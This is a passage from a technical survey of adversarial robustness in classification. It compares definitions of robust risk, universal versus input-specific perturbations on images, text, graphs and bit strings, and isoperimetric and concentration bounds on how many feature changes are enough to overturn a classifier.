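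The second condition is enough to make the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, even if true labels change within the ball. The two definitions can disagree only on inputs the classifier already gets wrong, so their risks differ by at most the clean error. This explains why the two robustness curves for Find-S were nearly identical. The clean error alone does not bound the difference between either risk and error-region risk, which also depends on how often the true label changes within the budget.

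### Whether the label is constant in the ball

Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant otherwise. Most experiments assume that every allowed perturbation is irrelevant. That assumption is reasonable for very small changes to photographs of boats and dogs. Gourdeau gives handwritten digits as a doubtful case, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered 100 images of digits, changing as few pixels as they could, and asked people to label the results. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The successful alterations changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784.

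In texts, the assumption fails much more for some attacks than for others. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 adults to label texts as positive or negative. They gave the original label to 88.78% of unaltered texts, but to only 71.86% of those altered by attacks that change words. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was between 50% and 60%, close to guessing. People also disagree about unaltered texts, so the drop of about 17 percentage points measures the attacks' effect better than the 28% of altered texts that people labelled differently.

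Graphs are harder to judge by eye. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs with two classes of nodes, where nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to be joined by an edge. Knowing how the graphs were generated, they could calculate each node's most likely class before and after an attack and use it as the true label. In one setting, joining a node to one node of the other class changed the true label for 9.1% of nodes. Two such edges changed it for 25.7%, three for 46.8% and four for 66.6%. Nodes in these graphs have few edges, so even a small budget can replace most of the evidence about their class.

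Ideally, we would choose a distance under which an input's label never changes within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Keeping labels constant within a small budget is a weaker requirement, so the result does not rule out choosing a cautious budget. But a budget small enough for the inputs whose labels change most easily may test very little on the others.

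### Counting only changes that preserve the label

Some researchers count an attack as successful only if the true label stays the same. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) requires the classifier's prediction to change while a reference classifier, which stands in for the truth, gives the same label. Muthukumar and colleagues also require an unchanged true label, so the true labelling itself has no adversarial perturbations. Balcan and colleagues call their version the constrained adversary loss, and show that a classifier robust under either error-region or corrupted-instance risk is also robust under this one.

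In the four-bit example with one flip, the constrained risk is 4/16. The four inputs are the three that are already misclassified and 1111, which a flip can turn into 1110 without changing the true label. The other six successes under the error-region definition, such as moving from 0100 to 1100, do not count under the constrained definition.

This avoids penalising a classifier for being right, but it also ignores mistakes on inputs whose true label has changed. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, the only successful attacks are on inputs it already misclassified. Gosch and colleagues therefore also measure over-robustness, where the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. In one setting, 30.3% of the robustness they measured for a standard graph neural network was over-robustness. With a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%, because it more often changed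 the prediction before the true label changed.

### Fidelity to the truth, and what it costs

The best argument for error-region risk is that users want correct answers near the boundary between classes, where a small change may justify changing the label. If adding one item to a form makes an applicant eligible for a loan, a bank does not want a classifier that ignores it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues similarly recommend this definition when many inputs lie close to the boundary, in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022).

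The experiment with digits shows how training for the other definitions can go wrong. On the images that people gave a new label, an undefended network's output matched that label 80% of the time, compared with only 27%, 38% and 47% for the three models most robust to changes in a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to keep the correct test label on 87% of images when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's label matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it only established that the network would keep the original label.

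Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that large language models had more trouble with short edits that change a task's meaning than with long or complicated wording. It recommends testing models with changes such as a different quantifier or unit. A test that rewards unchanged answers would count some of these failures as robustness.

Measuring error-region risk requires the true labels of altered inputs, and collecting more ordinary data may not remove this need. In the example with 000 and 111, suppose we do not know whether the true label is 1 only for 111 or for any majority of 1s. The majority classifier has an error-region risk of 1/2 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Both rules give the same labels to all the data we will ever see, so we cannot determine which risk is correct from any number of labelled examples.

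Theorists often handle this by letting the learner make queries. A membership query returns the true label of any input the learner chooses. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues introduced a stronger local equivalence query, which reports whether the classifier is correct throughout a ball and, if not, returns an input it gets wrong. People may be unable to answer such queries. Gourdeau and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a learning algorithm requested labels for handwritten characters that looked meaningless to the human labellers. Tramèr and colleagues had to recruit 40 people to measure this kind of failure on a few hundred altered digits.

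### Measuring risk with fewer labels

Corrupted-instance risk needs only the labels that come with the data. For each labelled input x, one searches the ball around x for an input x' whose prediction h(x') differs from x's label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses this definition because error-region risk is usually impossible to measure. The definition also works when there is no single true labelling, for example when two people label the same text differently, because h(x') is compared with whichever label came with x.

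It can also be the right definition in itself. If a malware author adds harmless features to a malicious program, the program is still malicious, and the detector should recover the original label. Balcan and colleagues describe a version for loans in which only applicants whose true label is a refusal alter their input, since the others have nothing to gain. In the four-bit example, with 1 meaning approval, this lowers the risk from 6/16 to 5/16 when one flip is allowed, because 1111 no longer counts.

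Corrupted-instance risk may still be good enough for comparing models even when some labels change. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments on artificial graphs, ordinary robustness scores and scores that accounted for label changes ranked the models in the same order when the attacks were strong enough. With weak attacks, the rankings could differ considerably.

Prediction-change risk can be estimated from any collection of inputs, without labels. Certificates also address this risk, since they prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Its weakness is that a classifier can score perfectly even if all its predictions are wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that a constant function is always certified robust, though it may be useless.

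For this reason, prediction-change risk is most useful together with the clean error. If an attack makes the answer differ from the original label, either the classifier was already wrong or its prediction changed. Corrupted-instance risk is therefore at most the sum of prediction-change risk and clean error. In the four-bit example, this upper bound is 5/16 + 3/16 = 8/16, and the true value is 6/16. A defender with few labels can use them to estimate the clean error, and estimate prediction-change risk on a much larger unlabelled collection. If the true label is constant in the ball, the sum is also an upper bound on error-region risk.

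## Universal and input-specific perturbations

The robust risks defined so far assume that the attacker sees each input before altering it. Some attackers, however, must choose an alteration before seeing any of the inputs. For example, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

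An input-specific attacker chooses a change for each input after seeing it. A universal attacker fixes one change in advance and applies it to every input. Both have the same budget and may know everything about the classifier. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) calls this difference the scope of the perturbation.

### Choosing before or after the input is known

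Let each allowed perturbation δ be a rule that turns any input x into an altered input δ(x) within the budget. Success can have any of the three meanings from the previous section. The two attackers then achieve:

universal risk = the maximum, over all δ, of Pr[δ succeeds on x]

input-specific risk = Pr[at least one δ succeeds on x]

The universal attacker chooses the single perturbation with the highest average success over all inputs. The input-specific attacker chooses the best perturbation for each input, and we then average its success over the inputs. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs and two perturbations, one that works only on the first two inputs and one that works only on the third. The universal attacker chooses the first perturbation and succeeds on half of the inputs, while the input-specific attacker uses both and succeeds on three quarters.

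The term "universal" comes from research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, treated an image as a vector of real numbers and looked for one vector v to add to every image. They called v universal if its length stayed below a set limit and h(x + v) differed from h(x) for at least a chosen share of images. The second condition measures prediction change, so they needed no true labels. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, point out that there is no natural success rate at which a perturbation starts to count as universal. Here the word describes only how the attacker chooses the change, regardless of how well it works.

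### What replaces addition

Symbols from a finite alphabet cannot be added like pixel values, so "the same change to every input" needs another meaning. The table shows three fixed changes applied to two five-bit strings.

| Fixed change | 10110 becomes | 00011 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Flip positions 1 and 4 | 00100 | 10001 |
| Overwrite positions 1 and 4 with 1 and 0 | 10100 | 10001 |
| Insert 01 at the front | 0110110 | 0100011 |

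Flipping is the closest to adding a vector. For larger alphabets, we can number the symbols from 0 to q − 1 and shift each chosen position by a fixed amount, starting again at 0 after q − 1. With four symbols, a shift of 3 turns 2 into 1. Each position has q − 1 shifts that change it, so the number of fixed shifts within budget k is exactly N, the size of the ball. But the numbering of words or categories is arbitrary, so few real attackers would use shifts on them, such as moving every applicant's occupation two places down an alphabetical list.

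Flipping makes sense for graphs. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) choose a few "anchor" nodes in advance. To attack any other node, they flip its links to these anchors, removing existing links and adding missing ones. For the attacked node and a second node, if a is 1 when they are linked and 0 otherwise, and p is 1 when the second node is an anchor and 0 otherwise, the new entry in the adjacency matrix is (1 − p)a + p(1 − a). This equals a when p = 0 and 1 − a when p = 1.

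Overwriting puts fixed symbols in fixed positions. For example, a fraudster might enter the same email provider on every form. Overwriting uses less of the budget on inputs that already have some of those symbols in place. Unlike a flip, it cannot be undone, because the altered string no longer shows what was replaced. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, a 2021 paper on the best possible classifier under attack, allows for this by describing changes to strings as a semigroup action, which requires that two changes in a row amount to another change of the same kind but does not require every change to be reversible.

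Insertion is the usual choice for text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) add a fixed string of words or characters, called a trigger, to the front or end of every text. One of their triggers, "zoning tapping fiennes", made a classifier label many positive film reviews as negative. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), which attacks a classifier of contract terms, also tries triggers in the middle of the text. Insertion makes the text longer, so the budget has to be an edit distance. Wallace and colleagues' input-specific attack also inserts a string, but the attacker picks it for one particular text. They consider the universal attack the greater threat because anyone can copy a trigger and use it without access to the classifier.

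Neither flipping nor overwriting is always the stronger attack. For the classifier x1 AND x2 on uniform bits with a budget of 2, overwriting both bits with 1 changes the prediction unless both were already 1, so it succeeds on 3/4 of inputs. Flipping any fixed set of bits changes at most half of the predictions.

The fixed-position attacker lies between the universal and input-specific attackers. This attacker commits in advance to the positions they will control, but chooses the symbols after seeing the rest of the input. To change a prediction, they also need to know what it was. For example, someone who controls two of the nine sensors that feed an alarm can send any readings from those two, but cannot switch to another pair.

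### How far apart the risks can be

The universal risk is never larger than the input-specific risk. Mummadi and colleagues prove this by noting that the input-specific attacker can use the best universal perturbation on every input. By the same argument, the fixed-position attacker's risk lies between the two, because that attacker can set the same symbols or apply the same flips on every input.

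There is also a limit in the other direction. For each perturbation, consider the set of inputs on which it succeeds. The input-specific attacker succeeds on every input that lies in at least one of these sets. The probability of landing in at least one set is at most the sum of their probabilities, and none of those exceeds the universal risk. With N fixed perturbations, this gives:

universal risk ≤ input-specific risk ≤ N × universal risk

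The argument works only if the fixed perturbations together reach every input in the ball around every x, as the N fixed shifts do. For overwriting, C(n,k)q^k replaces N, because we can reach any input in the ball by overwriting some k positions, if necessary with the symbols they already hold. Under the prediction-change definition, we can replace N with N − 1 for shifts, because the zero shift never changes the prediction.

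If the budget allows N different perturbations, and input-specific perturbations succeed on a share p of inputs, then some universal perturbation succeeds on at least a share p/N of all inputs. This bound is usually weak. There are 166,751 ways to flip at most three of 100 bits, so even if input-specific perturbations always succeed, the bound only guarantees a universal perturbation that works on about one input in 167,000.

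The gap between input-specific and universal risk has two parts, the attacker's loss from fixing the positions and the loss from fixing the symbols. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k positions, so the input-specific risk is at most C(n,k) times the fixed-position risk. There are q^k ways to fill them, so the fixed-position risk is at most q^k times the universal risk. For three positions out of 100 bits, the factors are 161,700 and 8, so positions account for most of the possible gap. For three positions in a text of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, the second factor is a trillion, so symbols account for most of it.

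### An address that selects the vulnerable bit

A small example shows that the upper bound can be reached. Each input has a 3-bit address followed by 8 data bits, numbered from 0 to 7. The classifier outputs the data bit whose number is given by the address. For the address 101, which is binary for 5, it outputs data bit 5. All eight addresses are equally likely. The attacker can flip one data bit but cannot change the address. We can model this restriction by assigning any change to the address a distance larger than the budget.

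An input-specific attacker reads the address and flips the data bit it selects, which changes every prediction. A universal attacker has to pick a data bit in advance, and flipping it changes the prediction only when the address selects that bit, which happens on 1/8 of inputs. The eight possible flips and the option of changing nothing give N = 9. The ratio between the two risks is therefore 8, or N − 1, the largest that the prediction-change version of the inequality allows.

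The fixed-position attacker also succeeds on only 1/8 of inputs, because choosing the value of data bit 5 doesn't help when the address selects data bit 2. The entire gap therefore comes from having to fix the position.

This works only if the address is protected. If the attacker could flip an address bit, the classifier would read a different data bit. When all the bits are uniform, the two data bits differ half of the time, so one fixed flip would change half of all predictions. The universal attacker would also do better if some addresses were more likely than others. For example, if half of all inputs had the address 101, always flipping data bit 5 would change at least half of the predictions.

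Mummadi and colleagues also consider attackers between the two extremes, who see a small group of inputs, called a heap, and must use one change for the whole group. In the address example, the addresses of two randomly drawn inputs match with probability 1/8. If they match, one flip changes both predictions; otherwise it changes only one. The average success rate is therefore 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16, or 56%. For groups of four it is 41%, and as the groups grow it approaches the universal attacker's 12.5%. Mummadi and colleagues prove that, in general, doubling the group size cannot raise the risk, and the risk never falls below the universal risk.

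### Majority and parity

In the next example, the classifier outputs the majority of nine uniform bits, and the budget is 2. Fixing the positions and fixing the symbols each reduce the attacker's success rate.

Suppose the attacker commits to two positions, and let s be the number of 1s among the other seven bits. The input can't reach five 1s if s is 2 or less, and it always has at least five if s is 5 or more, so the two controlled bits matter only when s is 3 or 4. Each of these values has probability 35/128.

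- A fixed-position attacker can produce either answer when s is 3 or 4, by setting both bits to 1 or both to 0. They succeed on 70/128 of inputs.
- A universal attacker who flips both bits also needs the two bits to be equal, because flipping a 0 and a 1 leaves the total unchanged. This halves the success rate to 35/128.
- A universal attacker who overwrites both bits with 1 succeeds when s is 3 or 4 and the original answer was 0. By symmetry, that is half of these inputs, so this also gives 35/128.
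- An input-specific attacker succeeds whenever the nine bits contain three, four, five or six 1s. This has probability (84 + 126 + 126 + 84)/512 = 105/128.

The same method gives the success rates for other budgets.

| Budget | Fixed overwriting | Fixed flips | Fixed positions, free values | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 54.7% | 82.0% |
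| 3 | 39.1% | 43.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

A second fixed flip adds nothing here, while a second fixed position doubles the success rate of an attacker who can choose its value.

The factor of 2 between fixed changes and free values also appears for real vectors. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a universal vector, which the attacker adds to every input, from a universal direction, which the attacker may add or subtract depending on the input. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, so moving every input the same way can push one class across it but moves the other class further away. If the classes are equally common, a universal vector therefore fools at most half of the inputs, while a universal direction can fool all of them. The universal direction resembles fixed positions with free values, and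 majority is itself a linear classifier, since it compares a sum with a threshold.

For parity, the effect of a universal perturbation depends on what is held fixed across inputs. Flipping any one position always changes the parity, so a single fixed flip changes every prediction, and knowing the input gives the attacker no advantage. If the attacker instead overwrites a fixed position with a fixed symbol, only half of the predictions change, because a uniform bit already holds that symbol half of the time. Overwriting more positions does not help, because the number of bits that actually change is odd with probability 1/2. An attacker who fixes the position but chooses the symbol for each input can again change every prediction.

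### Fixed flips and true labels

The definition of success can matter even more. On uniformly random bits, flipping a fixed set of positions cannot raise the error-region risk above the clean error, whatever the budget. The flipped input is also uniformly random, so the classifier is wrong about it as often as it is about the original. The same holds for fixed shifts over a larger alphabet.

The four-bit example from the previous section, with c = x1 AND x2 and h = x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4, has a clean error of 3/16. With a budget of 1, the best attacks achieve the following risks, in sixteenths.

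| Risk | Fixed flip | Fixed overwriting | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Corrupted-instance | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Error-region | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Overwriting can raise the error-region risk because it makes some strings more common than others. Setting the first bit to 1 produces more inputs with x1 = x2 = 1, where the classifier makes its mistakes. With a budget of 2, the attacker can set both bits to 1 and raise the error to 12/16.

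A perfect parity classifier is still correct after a fixed flip, even though its answer changes. A defender who knew about the flip could recover the original label by reversing every answer.

### Other uses of "universal"

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation applied to every input. Some papers instead use "universal" for results that hold for every classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves "universal" lower bounds on error under attack, which depend on the data but not on the classifier. The attacks in these theorems are input-specific, since an attack is a function that can perturb each input differently.

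Dohmatob also discusses a single fixed vector that fools every classifier on some share of the inputs, and calls it doubly universal. The attacker adds the vector to the inputs of one class so that they overlap as much as possible with those of the other class. No classifier can separate the two classes where they overlap. His formula selects the vector that maximises the distance between the two classes, but his derivation shows that the vector should minimise that distance. This attacker also needs to know the class of the input, because adding the same vector to both classes would leave them as far apart as before.

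Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used "doubly universal" in 2016 in a weaker sense, to mean that a perturbation computed for one neural network also worked fairly well on others. A perturbation computed for the network VGG-19 changed the predictions of each of the five other networks they tested on at least 53% of images. They tested only six networks, which does not establish that a single perturbation works on all classifiers.

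In information theory, a strategy is universal if it needs no knowledge of the probability distributions involved. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) study a defender who must decide which of two random sources produced a string of n symbols. The attacker sees the string and may alter it up to a limit. They find an attack that is universal and also "dominant", meaning that it is the best attack against any defender's rule that depends only on how often each symbol occurs. Both claims concern how quickly the defender's error probability shrinks as the string gets longer.

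For bits and a Hamming budget, the attacker lists every allowed combination of how many 0s to turn into 1s and how many 1s to turn into 0s. On a long string with a budget of 2, there are usually six combinations. The attacker picks one at random, then picks the positions at random. Most combinations may be useless against a given defender, but there are at most (n + 1)² of them, so the attacker picks the best one with probability at least 1/(n + 1)². This factor shrinks much more slowly than an exponential, so it does not affect the exponential rate at which the error falls.

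This attack is universal over distributions but input-specific in the sense used here, because the attacker sees the old string before drawing the new one. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) also considers an attacker who does not know the distribution, but calls this the "non-awareness" case, which avoids the ambiguity of "universal".

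### What image studies found

In the 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation per network from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10, while the largest value in an image averaged about 250. The perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of predictions, and their success rates on the new and original photographs differed by at most two percentage points. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, changed over 30% of one network's predictions on new images.

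The networks gave most of the perturbed images one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many images. To explain why one vector can fool a network on so many images, they proved in a 2017 paper that small universal perturbations exist if the decision boundaries around different images curve towards those images along shared directions. They also found such directions in real networks.

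Later studies found that universal perturbations differ from tailored ones in how they work as well as in strength. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, tailored perturbations added patterns from the scene the attacker wanted the network to see and weakened the edges of objects in the original image. Universal perturbations could only add patterns, because the attacker did not know where the edges would be. Triggers inserted into text have a similar limitation. An attacker can use one to add negative words to a review, but cannot delete "delightful" without knowing where it appears.

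This difference affected which defences worked. Mummadi and colleagues trained one network on tailored perturbations and another on perturbations shared by groups of five images. The two networks were similarly accurate on unaltered scenes. The researchers then searched for the smallest perturbation that made each network predict a chosen scene. The first network required a change of 11 per pixel for a tailored attack and 62.5 for a universal one, while the second required 5.9 and 111.7. Training against shared perturbations therefore gave more protection from universal attacks and less from tailored ones. These figures are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller perturbations.

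Park and colleagues compared universal and input-specific perturbations designed to produce a particular label. When magnified, the universal ones contained recognisable shapes, such as the heads of dogs and cats, while the input-specific ones looked like noise. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent after being shifted across the image, but the input-specific ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This makes some sense, since a pattern that must work on thousands of different images cannot depend on the exact position of anything in them.

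They then tested how much the perturbations revealed about what the network had learned. They gave each image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the results, so the perturbation was the only useful connection between image and label. The new network labelled 74.5% of ordinary images correctly when the perturbations were tailored to each image, but only 23.2% when they were universal. Guessing would give 10%. In a further test, sharing each perturbation among just 16 images reduced accuracy to 34.3%.

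Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than tailored ones did. This is compatible with the 2016 finding, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not compare the two kinds on the same networks. They also only required the label to change, whereas Park and colleagues required the second network to give the attacker's chosen label, which is harder.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation concentrated activity in fewer neurons than usual in the networks' deeper layers. The pattern resembled the one produced by the perturbation alone. They concluded that features of the perturbation dominate the prediction and the original image contributes little. The graph attack had a comparable effect. Zang and colleagues found that the anchors usually belonged to a single class, and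 that in one dataset the classifier assigned 99.9% of the fooled nodes to that class. Nodes that already belonged to it were never fooled.

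## How many changes overturn any classifier

An attacker who sees each input can overturn a classifier by changing a small share of the features, if the features are independent and the classifier already makes some mistakes. The number of changes grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of features. For 10,000 random bits and a clean error of 1%, flipping at most 117 bits per input is enough to raise the error to 50%. These are error-region attacks, meaning that the classifier gets the true label of the altered input wrong.

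The square root appears because independent features largely cancel out. A string of n fair coin flips has n/2 1s on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 10,000 bits, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so 99% of strings have fewer than 5,117 1s. An attacker who sees the input can choose to flip only 0s, so the attacker's changes don't cancel. Starting from a string with 5,000 1s, 117 flips produce one with 5,117, which is more than 99% of strings have. If the attacker had to fix the positions in advance, about half of them would already hold a 1, and the flips would mostly cancel.

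### The error region that is hardest to reach

With a budget of k flips, the error-region risk is the probability of the error region after it has grown by k steps, where each step adds every string one flip away. For a given clean error, the most robust classifier is the one whose error region grows most slowly.

Harper's theorem (1966), as stated in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (Przykucki and Roberts, 2018), says that Hamming balls grow most slowly, meaning that they have the smallest neighbourhoods among all sets of a given size in the bit cube (the set of all 2ⁿ bit strings). Most sizes fall between those of two balls, and for these the slowest-growing set is a ball plus part of the next layer. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) notes that this holds for any number of steps.

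In the earlier four-bit example, the classifier was wrong on three strings, and ten of the 16 were within one flip of an error. By Harper's theorem, any set of three four-bit strings has at least ten strings within one flip of it, counting the three themselves, so this classifier was as robust to one flip as its clean error allowed.

Other error regions are much easier to reach. Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever seven particular bits are all 1, which happens on 1/128 of inputs, or 0.8%. Half of all inputs have at least four of those bits set to 1, so three flips raise the error to 50%. Six flips raise it to 99%, however long the input is. Przykucki and Roberts prove that a set whose neighbourhood is close to the minimum size must be very close to a ball. This suggests a classifier can approach the limit only if its errors cluster around a single string.

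### Where 1.17 and 2.34 come from

The ball of radius r around the string of all 0s contains the strings with at most r ones. Its share of the cube is the probability that n fair coin flips give at most r heads. For large n, the number of heads is approximately normally distributed, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A normal distribution has 1% of its probability more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so a ball that holds 1% of the cube has a radius of about n/2 − 2.326 × √n/2.

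Each flip in the budget adds 1 to the radius. The ball holds half of the cube when its radius reaches n/2, which takes 2.326 × (√n/2) = 1.163√n flips. The same number of flips again takes the ball's radius to 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, where the ball holds 99% of the cube. Diochnos and colleagues give the bounds as 1.17√n and 2.34√n. Every other error region of the same size grows at least as fast, so the bounds hold for every classifier and every true labelling.

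| Number of bits | From 1% error to 50% | From 1% error to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 flips | 24 flips |
| 10,000 | 117 flips | 234 flips |
| 1,000,000 | 1,170 flips | 2,340 flips |

Longer inputs need more flips but a smaller share of their bits. In the middle column, that share falls from 12% to about 0.1%. The constants are exact only in the limit, but Diochnos and colleagues found that these values fitted direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits. They also proved the weaker bounds 1.52√n and 3.04√n for every n.

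For other error rates, let Φ⁻¹(p) be the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Raising the error from μ to μ′ then takes about √n × (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2 flips. The number of flips needed therefore grows only slowly as the clean error falls. With 10,000 bits, reaching 50% error takes 117 flips from a clean error of 1%, 155 from 0.1%, and 238 from one in a million.

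An attacker can do more when the budget limits only the average number of flips across inputs. Diochnos and colleagues show that, for large n, an attacker can make a classifier with 1% clean error wrong on every input using an average of less than 1.17√n flips.

### Larger alphabets and unequal probabilities

Few real features behave like fair coins. A field in a table may have fifty possible values, some much more common than others. We may not know which sets grow most slowly for such data, but it is enough that the distribution shows concentration of measure. This means that any set that is not too improbable lies close to almost all inputs.

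Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand that holds for every product distribution and every alphabet. If the error region has probability ε, the share of inputs more than k changes away from it is at most

e^(−k²/n) / ε

The formula does not include the alphabet size, q. Setting the share to 1/2 gives k = √(n ln(2/ε)), or 2.30√n changes when the clean error is 1%. Raising the error to 99% takes 3.03√n changes. With 10,000 features, these are 231 and 304 changes, compared with 117 and 234 for random bits.

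A short proof bounds the average number of changes. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the error region, and let a be the average of f over all inputs.

1. Changing one feature of x changes f(x) by at most 1.
2. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent variables, implies that such a function falls b or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2b²/n).
3. Inside the error region f is 0, which is a below the average. The region's probability therefore satisfies ε ≤ e^(−2a²/n).
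4. Solving for a gives a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2), or 1.52√n when ε is 1%.

These bounds can be too large to be useful. For the 545,333 features of the Android applications, 2.30√n is about 1,700 changes. But two average applications, with 48 features each, differ in at most 96 positions, so an attacker allowed 1,700 changes could turn one into the other.

### Finding the changes in polynomial time

When a damaging change exists, the attacker still has to find it. For 10,000 bits, about 10²⁷⁵ strings lie within 117 changes of the input. Random guessing rarely works. Suppose the classifier is wrong on strings with fewer than 5,000 ones, and the input has 5,050. Turning 51 ones into zeros is enough, but if the attacker flips 117 random positions, the flips mostly cancel, and this succeeds only a few times in a million.

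Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether a classifier could be safe in practice because attackers lack the computing power to find these changes. They showed that it cannot if the inputs come from a product distribution and the clean error is large enough. Their attack runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It needs the classifier's answers, the true labels and a way to draw random inputs.

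The attack goes through the features in order. At each one, it estimates the chance of ending in the error region if all later features were random. If some symbol would raise this chance by at least a threshold of about 1/√n, the attack writes that symbol. If no symbol would, but the existing one lowers the chance by at least that much, the attack replaces it with the best alternative. Otherwise it leaves the feature unchanged. The unchanged features move the chance up and down by small amounts that mostly cancel, so a number of changes proportional to √n can bring the chance close to 1.

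The constant depends heavily on the clean error ε. To leave only a share γ of inputs correctly classified, the attack makes at most (2/ε)√(n ln(2/γ)) changes on average. If ε and γ are both 1%, this is 460√n, which exceeds the number of features n unless n is over about 212,000. The bound becomes useless once ε is as small as about 1/√n.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this limitation by measuring changes in the chance of ending in the error region as ratios. With 10,000 features, the first attack does not respond to drops smaller than about one percentage point, so a chance of 0.5% can fall to zero. The new attack replaces any symbol that would cut the chance by more than a certain factor, so the chance never reaches zero. After the last feature the chance must be 0 or 1, so it is 1, and the altered input is in the error region.

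This also limits the number of changes. Let λ be the threshold on the natural logarithm of the ratio. Each change is worth at least λ, each unchanged feature loses at most λ²/2 on average, and the logarithm has to rise by ln(1/ε) in total. The average number of changes, M, therefore satisfies

λM − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

The best choice of λ gives M ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)), or 3.03√n for a clean error of 1%. This is exactly twice the bound of 1.52√n on the average distance to the error region.

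The calculation assumes that the attacker knows every probability exactly. In practice, the attack estimates the probabilities from random samples and stops in the rare cases where one becomes too small to estimate. Etesami and colleagues prove that this attack still needs only √n changes, up to a logarithmic factor, whenever the clean error is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The result also covers features with different weights, as long as the squares of the weights add up to n.

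Etesami and colleagues also prove that an efficient attack of this general kind must test strings far outside the ball, even though its final answer lies inside. An error-region attack therefore also needs the true labels of those strings, which people may be unable to supply.

### When fewer than √n changes do no harm

Some classifiers can withstand almost this many changes. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) study inputs with n real-valued features and a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*. Each feature is the label multiplied by s/√n, for some constant s, plus independent noise. The signal in each feature shrinks as n grows, at the rate that keeps the lowest possible error on unchanged inputs constant. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and s = 2.326, that error is 1%.

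The attacker can change k features to any values and succeeds if the prediction differs from the original label. The proposed classifier scores each feature by how strongly it favours +1 over −1, discards the k highest and k lowest scores, and adds up the rest, so extreme values help the attacker little.

Delgosha and colleagues prove that if k stays below n^(1/2−a) for some fixed a > 0, the classifier's error under attack tends to the lowest error possible without an attack. If k is above n^(1/2+a), the error of every classifier tends to at least one half, which is no better than guessing. The theorem does not cover the case where k is a fixed multiple of √n.

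The attack above the threshold works because each feature has almost the same distribution under both labels. The attacker changes just enough values to make the two distributions identical, which takes about 186 changes on average in the example with 1% clean error and 10,000 features. The altered features then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can recover it.

A similar calculation works for bits. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, and each of 10,000 bits independently matches it with probability 51.16%. A majority vote is then wrong on about 1% of inputs. An attacker raises the error rate to about 1.7% by flipping 10 bits, 9% by flipping 50, and 50% by flipping 117. The classifier does not need to discard any bits, because no single bit can outweigh the others.

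### When the argument fails

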